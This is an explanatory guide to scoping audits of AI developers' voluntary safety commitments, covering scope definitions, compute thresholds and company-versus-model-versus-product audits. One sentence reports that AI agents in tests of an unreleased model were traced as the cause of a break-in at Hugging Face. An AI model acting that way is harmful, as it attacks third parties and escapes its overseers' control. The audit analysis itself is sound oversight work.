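# Choosing which models, systems and dates to cover when auditing AI developers' voluntary commitments

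## What an audit of voluntary commitments has to decide first

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company about its conduct that no law requires it to make. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made many, such as promises to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to protect the files that hold a trained model, and to report what their products can and cannot do. A commitment audit is any structured outside assessment of whether companies keep these promises. Some audits consist of a few researchers reading company websites, while others would send inspectors to interview staff and read internal records. Either way, someone has to decide exactly what to assess before scoring begins. A large developer has many models in use at once and replaces them often, so the question "does this company test its models?" can have several true answers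 on the same day.

Four kinds of commitment come up most often. In July 2023, seven companies agreed with the Biden administration on eight promises about safety, security and trust, which they meant to keep until regulation on the same matters came into force. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists these promises. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, which cover risk management, accountability and openness to outsiders (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). Several developers have also written their own safety frameworks, an idea that METR, a research nonprofit, introduced in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes these frameworks as protocols for keeping the risks of state-of-the-art models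 at an acceptable level. The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which executives of six companies promised internal controls and outside audits, among other things.

The 2023 White House commitments are nearly the same for every signatory, so an auditor can use them to compare companies. A safety framework belongs to one company, which can revise it, and two developers may each follow their own framework and still behave very differently. Sixteen companies eventually signed the White House commitments and sixteen signed the ones in Seoul, but only nine signed both. No regulator checks whether companies keep these commitments or follow their frameworks. The 2026 accord has no penalties and no supervising agency, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, and the 2023 commitments had no monitoring mechanism.

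### Company, model, version and system

At the end of 2024, ChatGPT was a system run by the company OpenAI. A system is a model together with what surrounds it in use: an interface, hidden instructions, filters, and tools such as web search. Much of the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, a foundation model, which means a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many uses. GPT-4o and the smaller, cheaper GPT-4o mini belonged to the same model family, a group of related models. OpenAI had also changed GPT-4o since its launch that May, releasing more than one version under the same name.

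A promise can fail at one level, such as the model, and hold at another, such as the product built on it. Suppose a model will explain how to make a poison, but a filter in the chat product blocks the explanation. An auditor who tests only the product will miss a serious fault that testing the bare model would reveal. If another business builds a product on the same model with weaker filters, that product may have the same fault. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts risks in the same way, with dangerous capabilities and refusal behaviour at the model level, and access controls, logging and monitoring at the system level.

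The unit of analysis is the company, model, system or release that the auditor judges. The scope is the full set of companies, models, systems, activities and dates that the audit covers. The evidence is whatever the auditor reads or tests. These three can diverge without anyone noticing. When Wang and colleagues scored Anthropic, the verdict concerned the company, but several of the questions behind it concerned a single model, Claude 3.5. For three of those questions, the evidence was the model card (the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests) of the earlier Claude 3, which Anthropic had extended with an addendum. That may be reasonable, since a developer need not repeat itself, but a reader who sees only "Anthropic, 80%" cannot tell that part of the score rests on a document written for an earlier model.

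*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole system or organization. For example, a careful test of one model is good evidence about that model, but little evidence about who inside the company can copy it or whether anybody in charge reads the test results.

### Public documents and inside access

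Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and publicly available products, which they consider valuable but insufficient. Public documents seldom give the exact conditions of a test, and an outsider cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues argue for audits with deep, secure access to non-public information, and they define four assurance levels for how much confidence such audits can give. They say that current practice reaches the lowest level at best and that the top two are not yet feasible.

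Asking companies questions is a middle course between reading their websites and inspecting them from inside. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades whole companies on safety, and the highest grade in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) was Anthropic's C+. The institute supplements the public record with a questionnaire. In one item, included in its *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), it asks which safeguards a company requires before its own staff make broad use of a frontier model, which a product page is unlikely to mention. The answers are still self-reported.

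An evaluator with inside access may still not cover every kind of commitment. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 model assessments, and that five large developers had agreed to let it evaluate models before release. Those evaluations go deeper than any public document, but they cover only models. They don't cover, for example, a company's promise to pay outsiders who report flaws.

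Two checks of the same promise, made about five months apart, show how much the choice of evidence matters. For MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), journalists asked the seven original signatories what they had done. The six that replied all said that internal and external testers probed their models for flaws, a practice known as red-teaming. The magazine rated progress on that commitment "Good". Wang and colleagues, who counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, gave Amazon and Microsoft no credit for external red-teaming. Nothing suggests that either company stopped testing between the two checks. The magazine accepted a reply to a journalist as evidence, while the researchers required a public document that met a written criterion.

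### How Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies

The study by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani is the first comprehensive audit of the 2023 White House commitments. It is unusually easy to examine in detail because it publishes every judgement with its reasons. It covers all 16 signatories: the seven of July 2023, eight that joined that September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

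The commitments include no test for whether a company has met them. The researchers therefore divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as "protect children" and "insider threat detection program". Each indicator is a yes-or-no question tied to an excerpt from the White House text. Applying them to 16 companies required 480 judgements. The researchers collected each company's main documents by hand, then ran an automated search with a language model for every pair of company and indicator, and read the results. They accepted only material that the company had deliberately published, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analyses. Where an indicator concerned a particular model or system, they looked at the company's flagship, which they took to represent the developer.

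Two of the researchers scored every pair independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%), and the whole group settled the other 117 by discussion. That is respectable agreement for a text this vague, but two informed people with the same documents still differed on about one judgement in four. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's total. Given this much disagreement, a gap of one or two indicators between companies should not carry much weight.

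OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic followed at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, or four indicators. The mean was 53.3% and the median 50.0%. Scores varied just as much between commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
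| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Because every indicator counts the same, public reporting has three and a half times the weight of third-party reporting in a company's total. Averaging the scores for the eight commitments instead lowers the mean to 49% and moves Microsoft ahead of Google. Neither method is the correct one, since the White House did not rank its commitments.

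The figure for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would want) needs caution because the paper gives it as both 17% and 22.9%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which the grid of scores credits with all three weight-security indicators but the text lists among the companies with none. Without those three points, the total falls from 11 out of a possible 48 to eight, or 17%. Adjusting for them and a one-point mismatch for Scale AI lowers the overall mean from 53.3% to 52.5%, which probably explains why the abstract of the version that Wang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings gives 52%. The general picture stays the same, but these discrepancies show how few judgements a headline percentage depends on.

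Wang and colleagues give a company a 1 on an indicator when they find a company document that is sufficient to show that it did what the indicator requires. Everything else gets a 0, including cases where they found nothing. Adobe, for instance, tests its image generator Firefly internally but gets a 0 for internal red-teaming because it is unclear which risks the tests cover. A company can therefore score low without having broken its commitments, because the scores measure only what it has publicly demonstrated.

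A fair objection to this rule is that a company's silence doesn't always mean it broke a promise. The researchers note that only the public reporting commitment obliged companies to publish anything, and a company might have good reasons to keep quiet about, say, how it catches disloyal employees. (The White House text is slightly stricter, because companies also promised to disclose their testing procedures under red-teaming.) Silence is therefore a failure on the seven public reporting indicators but ambiguous on most of the others. The researchers defend the rule on the grounds that the promises were public and high-profile, that companies control their own scores under it, and that at least one company had published enough to earn the point on each weight-security indicator. These reasons justify using the scores to measure public accountability, but not to measure what companies actually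 did.

A score of 1 also needs careful interpretation. The researchers awarded the point by default where an indicator did not apply. Anthropic made no models that generate images or audio, so it received all four watermarking points this way. Without those four indicators, its score is 20 out of 26, or 76.9%, nearly the same as Google's. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta earned the point on protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

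Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, has a similar effect on scores. Its six members averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership alone could satisfy up to two indicators on information sharing, so perhaps 7 points of the 34-point gap come from having joined. The rest comes from differences in what the companies had published.

### The decisions, in order

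Default points, missing documents and a predecessor's model card all trace back to choices someone made before scoring began. An auditor has five such choices to make, and it helps to make them in this order because each one limits the next.

1. **Which models does the text cover?** Some of the 2023 promises apply only to models more powerful than those already released, so a widely used model can fall outside them altogether.
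2. **What does each promise attach to?** A bug bounty concerns systems, while support for a trust and safety team concerns the company. A promise to protect model weights means little for a company that mostly uses other people's models.
3. **Which model should the auditor examine,** where a promise concerns models and the developer has several? Wang and colleagues chose the flagship, which is the usual answer but not the only one.
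4. **Which date, and which version?** Their evidence stops at 31 December 2024. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding which was accurate when the auditor made it can mislead within days or weeks.
5. **How wide should the audit go?** Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models other than the flagship may also fall under the commitments. Brundage and colleagues would go much further, to the company's practices as a whole and to models that only its own staff can use.

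## Reading which models a commitment covers

Most commitments cover only "frontier" models, or models stronger than some point of comparison. An auditor who overlooks that limit may fault a company for not testing a model it never promised to test. The limit is easy to overlook. In the White House commitments, it appears in a single sentence above the list of promises, and in the Seoul commitments, it appears after the list.

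The auditor should therefore find the definition first and mark every clause that depends on it. The auditor should then list the models the company has built since it signed and sort them into those the commitment covers, those it doesn't, and those an outsider can't place. The published results should include the last group, because leaving it out would make the audit look more certain than it is.

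Companies and governments have defined covered models in five ways: by comparison with the whole industry, by comparison with the company's own earlier models, by a general description of capability, by the amount of computation used in training, and by an official decision about each model. A model can meet one definition but not another.

### More powerful than what?

OpenAI reproduced the full July 2023 commitments on its website, including the scope sentence that precedes the promises. Under that sentence, commitments that "mention particular models" cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The model-specific promises therefore did not cover any model in use on the day of the announcement, including GPT-4.

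Two months later, in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* changed the comparison, applying the promises to models that are more powerful overall than the signatory's own "current most advanced model", meaning the best one "produced by the company" so far. The promises are almost word for word the same, although the September text lets a company concentrate its red-teaming on risks relevant to the model's capabilities and use.

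The new wording matters most for companies that don't lead the industry. If such a company releases a model that is better than its previous ones but still behind the leaders, the September text requires red-teaming and a public report, while the July text requires nothing. Some of the companies that joined in September, such as Adobe and Palantir, were not competing to build the most capable general model, and the July sentence might never have covered anything they made. That probably explains the change, though the document gives no reason. For the company with the best model in the industry, the two sentences have nearly the same effect.

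Both sentences contain the word "current", and neither text makes clear which date it refers to. If it refers to 2023, the baseline is fixed, and a model released in 2026 has to beat only GPT-4, or the company's own best model of September 2023. Most new models from a large developer would then be covered. If it refers to the new model's release date, the baseline moves, and the model has to beat the best one available that day. The list of named models in the July text looks like a snapshot, which favours a fixed baseline. The word "frontier" favours a moving one, since the companies meant the promises to last until regulation replaced them and must have expected the frontier to advance.

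Neither argument is decisive, so the auditor has to choose a baseline and explain why. Any model that is covered under the moving baseline is also covered under the fixed one. An auditor who plans to accuse a company of breaking its commitment should therefore rely on the moving baseline, which the company could hardly dispute, and use the fixed baseline to describe how far its practice extends beyond that minimum.

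The choice of baseline matters most for smaller models released later. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, for example, about two months after GPT-4o. With a moving baseline, GPT-4o mini falls outside both scope sentences, however many people use it. With a fixed baseline, the auditor must judge whether it was more powerful than GPT-4, and neither text defines "overall more powerful". A model can be better at programming and worse at languages. An outsider can compare models on a public index that combines many benchmarks, but in a close case the result depends on how the index weights them. The auditor should therefore choose the index before looking at the scores.

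Even so, an outsider can apply these tests without secret information if the comparison is with released models. The examples in the July text make that comparison, but the September text refers to the most advanced model a company has "produced", which could be one it has never released. Read literally, the September text would exclude a new product that is weaker than an unreleased model, even if the product is the best model the company has ever sold. Such unreleased models do exist. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that OpenAI researchers traced the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to agents in tests of an unreleased model. The practical solution is to compare each release with the company's earlier releases and to state that this departs from the literal wording of the September text.

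The argument for relative tests is that a model weaker than those already publicly available adds little new danger, so testing effort should go to models that can do something new. This argument holds up fairly well for weapons and cyberattacks, provided the weaker model's safeguards are no worse. It is weak for bias and discrimination, which the White House red-teaming promise also lists, because that harm depends heavily on how many people use the model.

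### Which promises the scope sentence limits

No promise in either White House text names a particular model, so on the most literal reading the scope sentence would limit nothing. It makes more sense to apply it to the clauses that contain the words "within scope" or "in scope". Five of the eight commitments have one:

- red-teaming, for major public releases of new models
- security, for the unreleased weights of models
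- rewards for outsiders who report flaws in systems
- watermarking or provenance data, for content from publicly available systems
- public reports, for new significant model releases

The commitments on sharing information, researching societal risks and helping to address society's greatest challenges have no such clause, so a company with no model in scope is still committed to sharing information.

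The five limited commitments account for 19 of the 30 indicators that Wang and colleagues used. Some of the 19 don't concern a model, but a company with no model in scope could dispute many of the rest. Wang and colleagues examined each company's flagship, the model most likely to be in scope. But even the flagship may be out of scope for a July signatory that has fallen behind the industry.

The terms "major" and "significant" in the five clauses are undefined, so a company can call a release minor and claim that it doesn't have to report on it. Two of the clauses refer to systems in scope, but the scope sentence defines only models. The natural reading is that a system is in scope when the model inside it is. The security clause, unlike those on red-teaming and reporting, covers models that a company uses only internally. A company could therefore have to protect a model's weights without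 having to publish a report on the model.

Auditors also need to decide whether the September wording binds the seven companies that signed in July. The September document doesn't settle this, because it lists no signatories and doesn't mention the July text. Better evidence suggests that the July wording applies, since the seven agreed to that text and OpenAI's own copy has the July scope sentence. Applying the September test to Meta or Amazon may therefore score them on a promise they never made. Still, it would be odd if the White House had wanted weaker duties for large developers than for companies that joined later.

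The most defensible approach is to apply the July sentence to the first seven companies and the September sentence to the eight that joined that month. Apple joined in 2024 and most likely accepted the later wording. The auditor can then apply the September sentence to every company as a check. This check changes little for the company with the strongest model, but it could bring several models into scope for a July signatory with weaker models.

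### The Seoul definition

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". They also limit every reference to models or systems in the commitments to frontier ones, so the auditor doesn't need to look for "within scope" in each clause.

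The Seoul definition is wider than the July 2023 White House one because the word "match" includes models that tie with the leader, while the White House text covers only models that are ahead. The Seoul definition also covers systems, so a model that reaches the top level only with added tools, or with a great deal of computing time per question, can qualify as part of a system.

The Seoul promises also apply earlier in a model's life, because signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". Nobody knows exactly how capable a half-trained model will be, so a developer has to treat a model as frontier AI if it expects the model to reach that level. An auditor who looks only at released models will miss some that the promises cover, including any that the company abandoned or kept for itself.

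Signatories in Seoul also affirmed a list of current best practices, which repeats the eight White House commitments in shortened form. The nine companies that signed both documents therefore promised red-teaming twice, with different coverage. If one of the original seven releases a model that only matches the best one on the market, the July 2023 White House text, read with a moving baseline, does not require red-teaming it, but the Seoul text does. An auditor who reads only the White House text could wrongly conclude that the company never promised to red-team that model.

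The definition doesn't specify how close a model must come to "match" the most advanced models. If it has to equal the single best one, only one or two companies at a time have any frontier models. Most of the signatories, including Naver, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute, would then have made promises about models they don't have. If "the most advanced models" means a leading group, the auditor has to decide where the group ends. One option is to include every model that scores at least 90% of the best score on a public index. If the best score is 60, the cutoff is 54 and a model that scores 55 is covered. If a rival raises the best score to 62 the next month, the cutoff rises to 55.8 and the same model is no longer covered. The auditor therefore has to compare scores as of a fixed date, most sensibly the model's release date.

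Loose wording does last longer. A list of models or a numerical cutoff written in May 2024 would have been out of date within a year or two, while "the most advanced models" still has a clear general meaning. The signatories also acknowledged that the science was changing and promised to publicly explain any change in their approach.

### Training compute as a template

Legislators have preferred to define covered models by a number. When a company makes a commitment about its "frontier models" without defining the term, an auditor can borrow the definitions in the laws described here, though those laws don't define the terms used in voluntary commitments.

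Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform while training a model. Its unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for text models estimates training compute as 6 × parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) × tokens (the word fragments in the training data). A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

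| Law | Category | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model | More than 10²³ FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text (an indication only) |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP in total (a presumption) |
| California SB 53 | Frontier model | Foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Frontier model | Same as California |

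The model in the example is above the European line for systemic risk and below the American one.

The 10²³ figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), while the AI Act itself sets the presumption at 10²⁵. Both thresholds have exceptions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP solely to transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the 10²⁵ threshold, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

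*California SB 53* (2025) also applies a revenue test to the developer. It places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A model can therefore meet the law's definition even if its developer has few duties. An auditor who borrows the definition should decide whether to borrow the revenue test as well, since a small company's voluntary commitment counts as much as a large one's.

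New York changed the definition in its law before the law took effect, so anyone who works from the 2025 text will apply a cost test that no longer exists. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required both 10²⁶ operations and a compute cost above $100 million. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced that definition with California's and added the $500 million revenue test. The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

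### How far outsiders can check the number

The Commission chose compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. Outsiders often can't estimate it, because many companies publish neither quantity. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models above the EU's 10²³ threshold and another 126 that were possibly above it, which left more than a third of the candidates unconfirmed.

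The alternative is to estimate compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the training time. Suppose a company is known to have used 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% efficiency for 100 days, the total is 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 50% efficiency for 150 days, it is 1.3 × 10²⁶. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, but the model would count as a frontier model in California only under the second. An auditor in this position should publish the range and mark the model as impossible to classify.

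### Later training, modified models and distillation

Under the California and New York definitions, the count of training operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on selected data), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. If a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then spends 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the result is a frontier model, although neither stage alone exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold. A lightly modified successor to a frontier model is also a frontier model, because its count includes all the operations used to train the earlier one.

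Fine-tuning another company's frontier model doesn't make a company a "frontier developer", because that term depends on how much compute the company itself has used or intends to use. Under the EU guidelines, by contrast, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that a company that doesn't know the original figure, as is often the case, uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the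 one-third threshold.

Companies also have some control over which updates count as new versions that must be reported. California's SB 53 requires a public report for a new frontier model and for a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide what is substantial. Two developers could therefore make the same update and only one would have to report it. An auditor who uses SB 53's definition also has to read each company's framework.

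Distillation is the largest gap in the current American definitions. It trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, giving it much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. New York's 2025 text covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the smaller model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million, but the 2026 amendment dropped that clause. For example, if a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a model distilled from a frontier model using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $7 million to train. The 2025 text would have covered this model. On the natural reading of the current text, it is not a frontier model, because its own training run is only a twentieth of the threshold and a freshly trained model is not clearly a modification of the one it learned from.

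Thresholds based on training compute also leave out the compute a model uses when it runs. A model given an hour can solve problems that it can't solve in ten seconds, yet its training compute is the same in both cases.

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but considers it the most suitable approach at present and may change it. Developers can usually tell before training whether a model will exceed a compute threshold, which they cannot do with a capability test. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future and might then require new legislation.

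SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. One criterion is whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats which companies such policies should cover as one of the design choices California faces as implementation begins. Because the definitions could change, auditors who adopt the 10²⁶ line should record which version of the law they used.

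### Covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order under which the government itself identifies the models covered. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several departments to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency determines which models qualify after consulting other officials.

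Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. That section does not authorize a mandatory licence for new models.

An outsider can't reproduce the resulting list because the tests are classified and the White House has no plans to publish the framework (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). According to Nolan, the framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said it doesn't clearly define either condition. It appears not to cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. That would exclude the strongest models from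 Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which Nolan describes as the ones that worry Washington most.

The designation also depends on one kind of ability, a model's cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A model that gave dangerous help with biology but was mediocre at hacking might not qualify, even though the White House red-teaming promise covers both risks.

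Testing capability directly has an advantage over counting compute because it can catch a small model with one dangerous skill. In July 2026, before the framework existed, Google said it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialized model from its line of lighter, cheaper models. A compute threshold could easily miss a model like this. There is also a case for keeping the tests secret, because developers could train their models to pass published tests and adversaries could learn which abilities the government fears most. These risks justify hiding the test questions, but they are a weaker reason to hide the general definition or the names of models already on sale. Forlini found it unclear whether national security was the reason for the secrecy at all.

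Auditors can therefore learn about designations only from the companies. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers, so an auditor can ask each company whether the government has designated any of its models. The company doesn't have to answer, and the auditor should record any answer as self-reported. If a company doesn't answer, that isn't evidence that its models fall below the threshold.

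### Applying the five definitions to three models

Consider three closed models released in 2026. The first is a leading company's strongest model, which is better than everything else on the market and took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The second is a lagging company's strongest model to date, which is about a year behind the industry's best and took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The third is a small model that the leading company distilled from its strongest one, using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and released some months later. It is weaker than the leading company's best model but stronger than any model available in 2023.

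| Definition | Leader's strongest model | Lagging company's strongest model | Leader's small later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry comparison (July 2023), moving baseline | Yes | No | No |
| Company comparison (September 2023), moving baseline | Yes | Yes | No |
| Either 2023 text, baseline fixed in 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capability class (Seoul) | Yes | Only with a generous margin for "match" | Only with a generous margin for "match" |
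| Training compute, EU systemic risk (10²⁵) | Presumed | Presumed | No, unless the Commission designates it |
| Training compute, California and New York (10²⁶) | Yes | No | No |
| Government designation (Executive Order 14409) | Probably, but outsiders can't confirm it | Unknown | Unknown |

The leading company's strongest model is in scope in every case where an outsider can determine scope, so an audit of that model alone will rarely be wrong about coverage. Whether the other two models are covered depends on the definition, and so does their developer's score.

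Suppose the leader published a full safety report on its strongest model and nothing on the small one. It would have reported on the only covered model under a moving baseline, but on just one of two under a fixed baseline. Most of its customers may well use the small model.

The lagging company's result can change even more. Suppose it published nothing about its strongest model. Under the July sentence with a moving baseline, it had no covered model and so broke no promise. An auditor who followed Wang and colleagues' rule on default points would give it full marks for reporting. Under the September sentence, it would get a zero.

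## Deciding whether a promise is tested on the company, a model or a product

After establishing which models a commitment covers, an auditor still has to decide what to examine. The White House text mixes promises about whole companies, single models and finished products, sometimes within one commitment. An auditor can sort them by asking what a company would have to do to break each one.

The promise to maintain a trust and safety team is tested on the company, because disbanding the team would break it for every product. Red-teaming is tested on the model, because the text requires it for all major public releases of new models in scope. A company that skips one release has broken the promise, even if it tested the previous model carefully. The security promise covers the unreleased weights of every model in scope, including models the company has stored and never sold, and one badly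 protected copy is enough to break it. The watermarking promise covers audio and visual content from publicly available systems, so it is tested on the system. A company breaks it if its image generator produces realistic pictures with no watermark or provenance data, whichever model the generator uses. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws, are also tested on systems.

### Sorting the 30 indicators

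The split below is based on the White House excerpt that Wang and colleagues list for each indicator. They did not sort the indicators this way.

| What the promise attaches to | Indicators | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Information sharing (4); work on a shared technical framework for identifying AI content (1); trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and child protection (4); research on society's challenges, education and public understanding (3) | 12 |
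| Each new model release | Red-teaming (3); public reporting (7) | 10 |
| Every unreleased model in scope | Security of model weights (3) | 3 |
| Systems | Bug bounties (2); watermarking of audio, watermarking of images and tools that detect the company's own content (3) | 5 |

A few placements are debatable. An insider threat programme usually covers a whole company, although the White House text presents it as a way to protect weights. Moving it to the company level would bring that level to 13 indicators and leave two for unreleased models. The headings on red-teaming and reporting mention both models and systems, but the text below them requires action only for new model releases. The watermarking commitment also covers two levels. Three of its indicators concern what a company's systems produce, while the fourth is working with other companies and standards bodies, which a company can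 do without selling an image generator.

Sorting the points by level changes how the leading companies compare. These are the points that the six highest scorers earned in the study's tables:

| Company | Company (of 12) | New releases (of 10) | Unreleased weights (of 3) | Systems (of 5) | Total (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 24 |
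| Google | 10 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 23 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 22 |
| Meta | 9 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Amazon | 8 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 20 |

Anthropic has the best score of the six companies on model releases and the worst on promises about the company, so its rank depends on which of these an auditor checks. Most of the company-level points it missed concern work outside model development. For example, it offers courses on using Claude, but the researchers gave no credit for them because they don't specifically target students or workers. Someone deciding whether to trust Anthropic's safety reports needs the score on releases, which can't be worked out from the total of 24.

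### Governance, model and application audits

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides audits by what the auditor examines. A governance audit examines the company that designs and distributes a large language model, the kind of foundation model behind most chat products. A model audit examines the model after its initial training but before its release, and an application audit examines a product built on the model.

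Earlier work on AI auditing focused on checking applications, such as systems for recruitment, online search and medical diagnosis, against requirements that often came from one sector. That approach is hard to apply to foundation models, because one company typically trains the model and many others adapt it. An audit of a recruitment tool covers only one of the model's uses, but an auditor who tests the model alone can't fully assess its risk, which depends partly on where other companies deploy it.

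The three kinds of audit answer different questions about the White House promises:

- **Governance audits** can establish whether a company has a trust and safety team with real authority, who can copy its model weights, and whether anyone checks for disloyal employees. They can't establish that a given model is safe, because a company with good procedures can still release a model with a serious flaw.
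- **Model audits** can measure what a model is able to do and how easily it gives dangerous help. They reveal little about what happens after another business adds its own data, tools and filters, and nothing about the company's security.
- **Application audits** can check whether a product marks its images or blocks a harmful request. A good result holds only for that product. Another product built on the same model might fail the same check.

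Mökander and colleagues argue that meaningful assurance requires coordinated audits of the company, the model and the product, with the results of each informing the others. If a model audit found that a model gives unreliable medical advice in Spanish, the auditor of a Spanish health app built on it would know what to test. The argument is sound, but the procedure is an untested proposal. Mökander and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers had not yet shown empirically how well proposals for governing language models work. They leave open who should carry out the audits, which matters here because an outsider can't examine a model before release without the company's cooperation.

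Checking a promise about a model often requires a governance audit of the company rather than an audit of the model. A company that promises to red-team a model is promising an action, so the auditor needs records of the testing, which belong to a governance audit. A model audit can't establish whether the testing took place, because it could find a dangerous fault in a model that the company had red-teamed for months and no fault in one that it had never tested. Promises about weight security also require a governance audit, since running a model doesn't show who can copy its files.

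The 13 indicators about models all require the company to test the model, guard it or publish information about it. None requires the model itself to have a particular property. Model audits are still useful for checking whether a published report is accurate, which is a stricter test than whether it exists. Application audits can settle more on their own. For example, an auditor can check an image watermark by generating images and running the company's detection tool on them.

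### Evidence from the wrong level

An auditor who sorts the promises correctly can still accept evidence about the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues' criteria for limiting access to weights require controls that are specific to weights. Cohere received no point for restricting access to its cloud infrastructure, and Inflection received none for restricting access to data and code. Google did receive the point, although the stated reason is only that it limits access to staff with a business need, and the source is a general document on how Google protects its production services. Google may well protect its weights in this way, but the evidence is about its services in general, so it would not have received the point under the standard applied to Cohere and Inflection.

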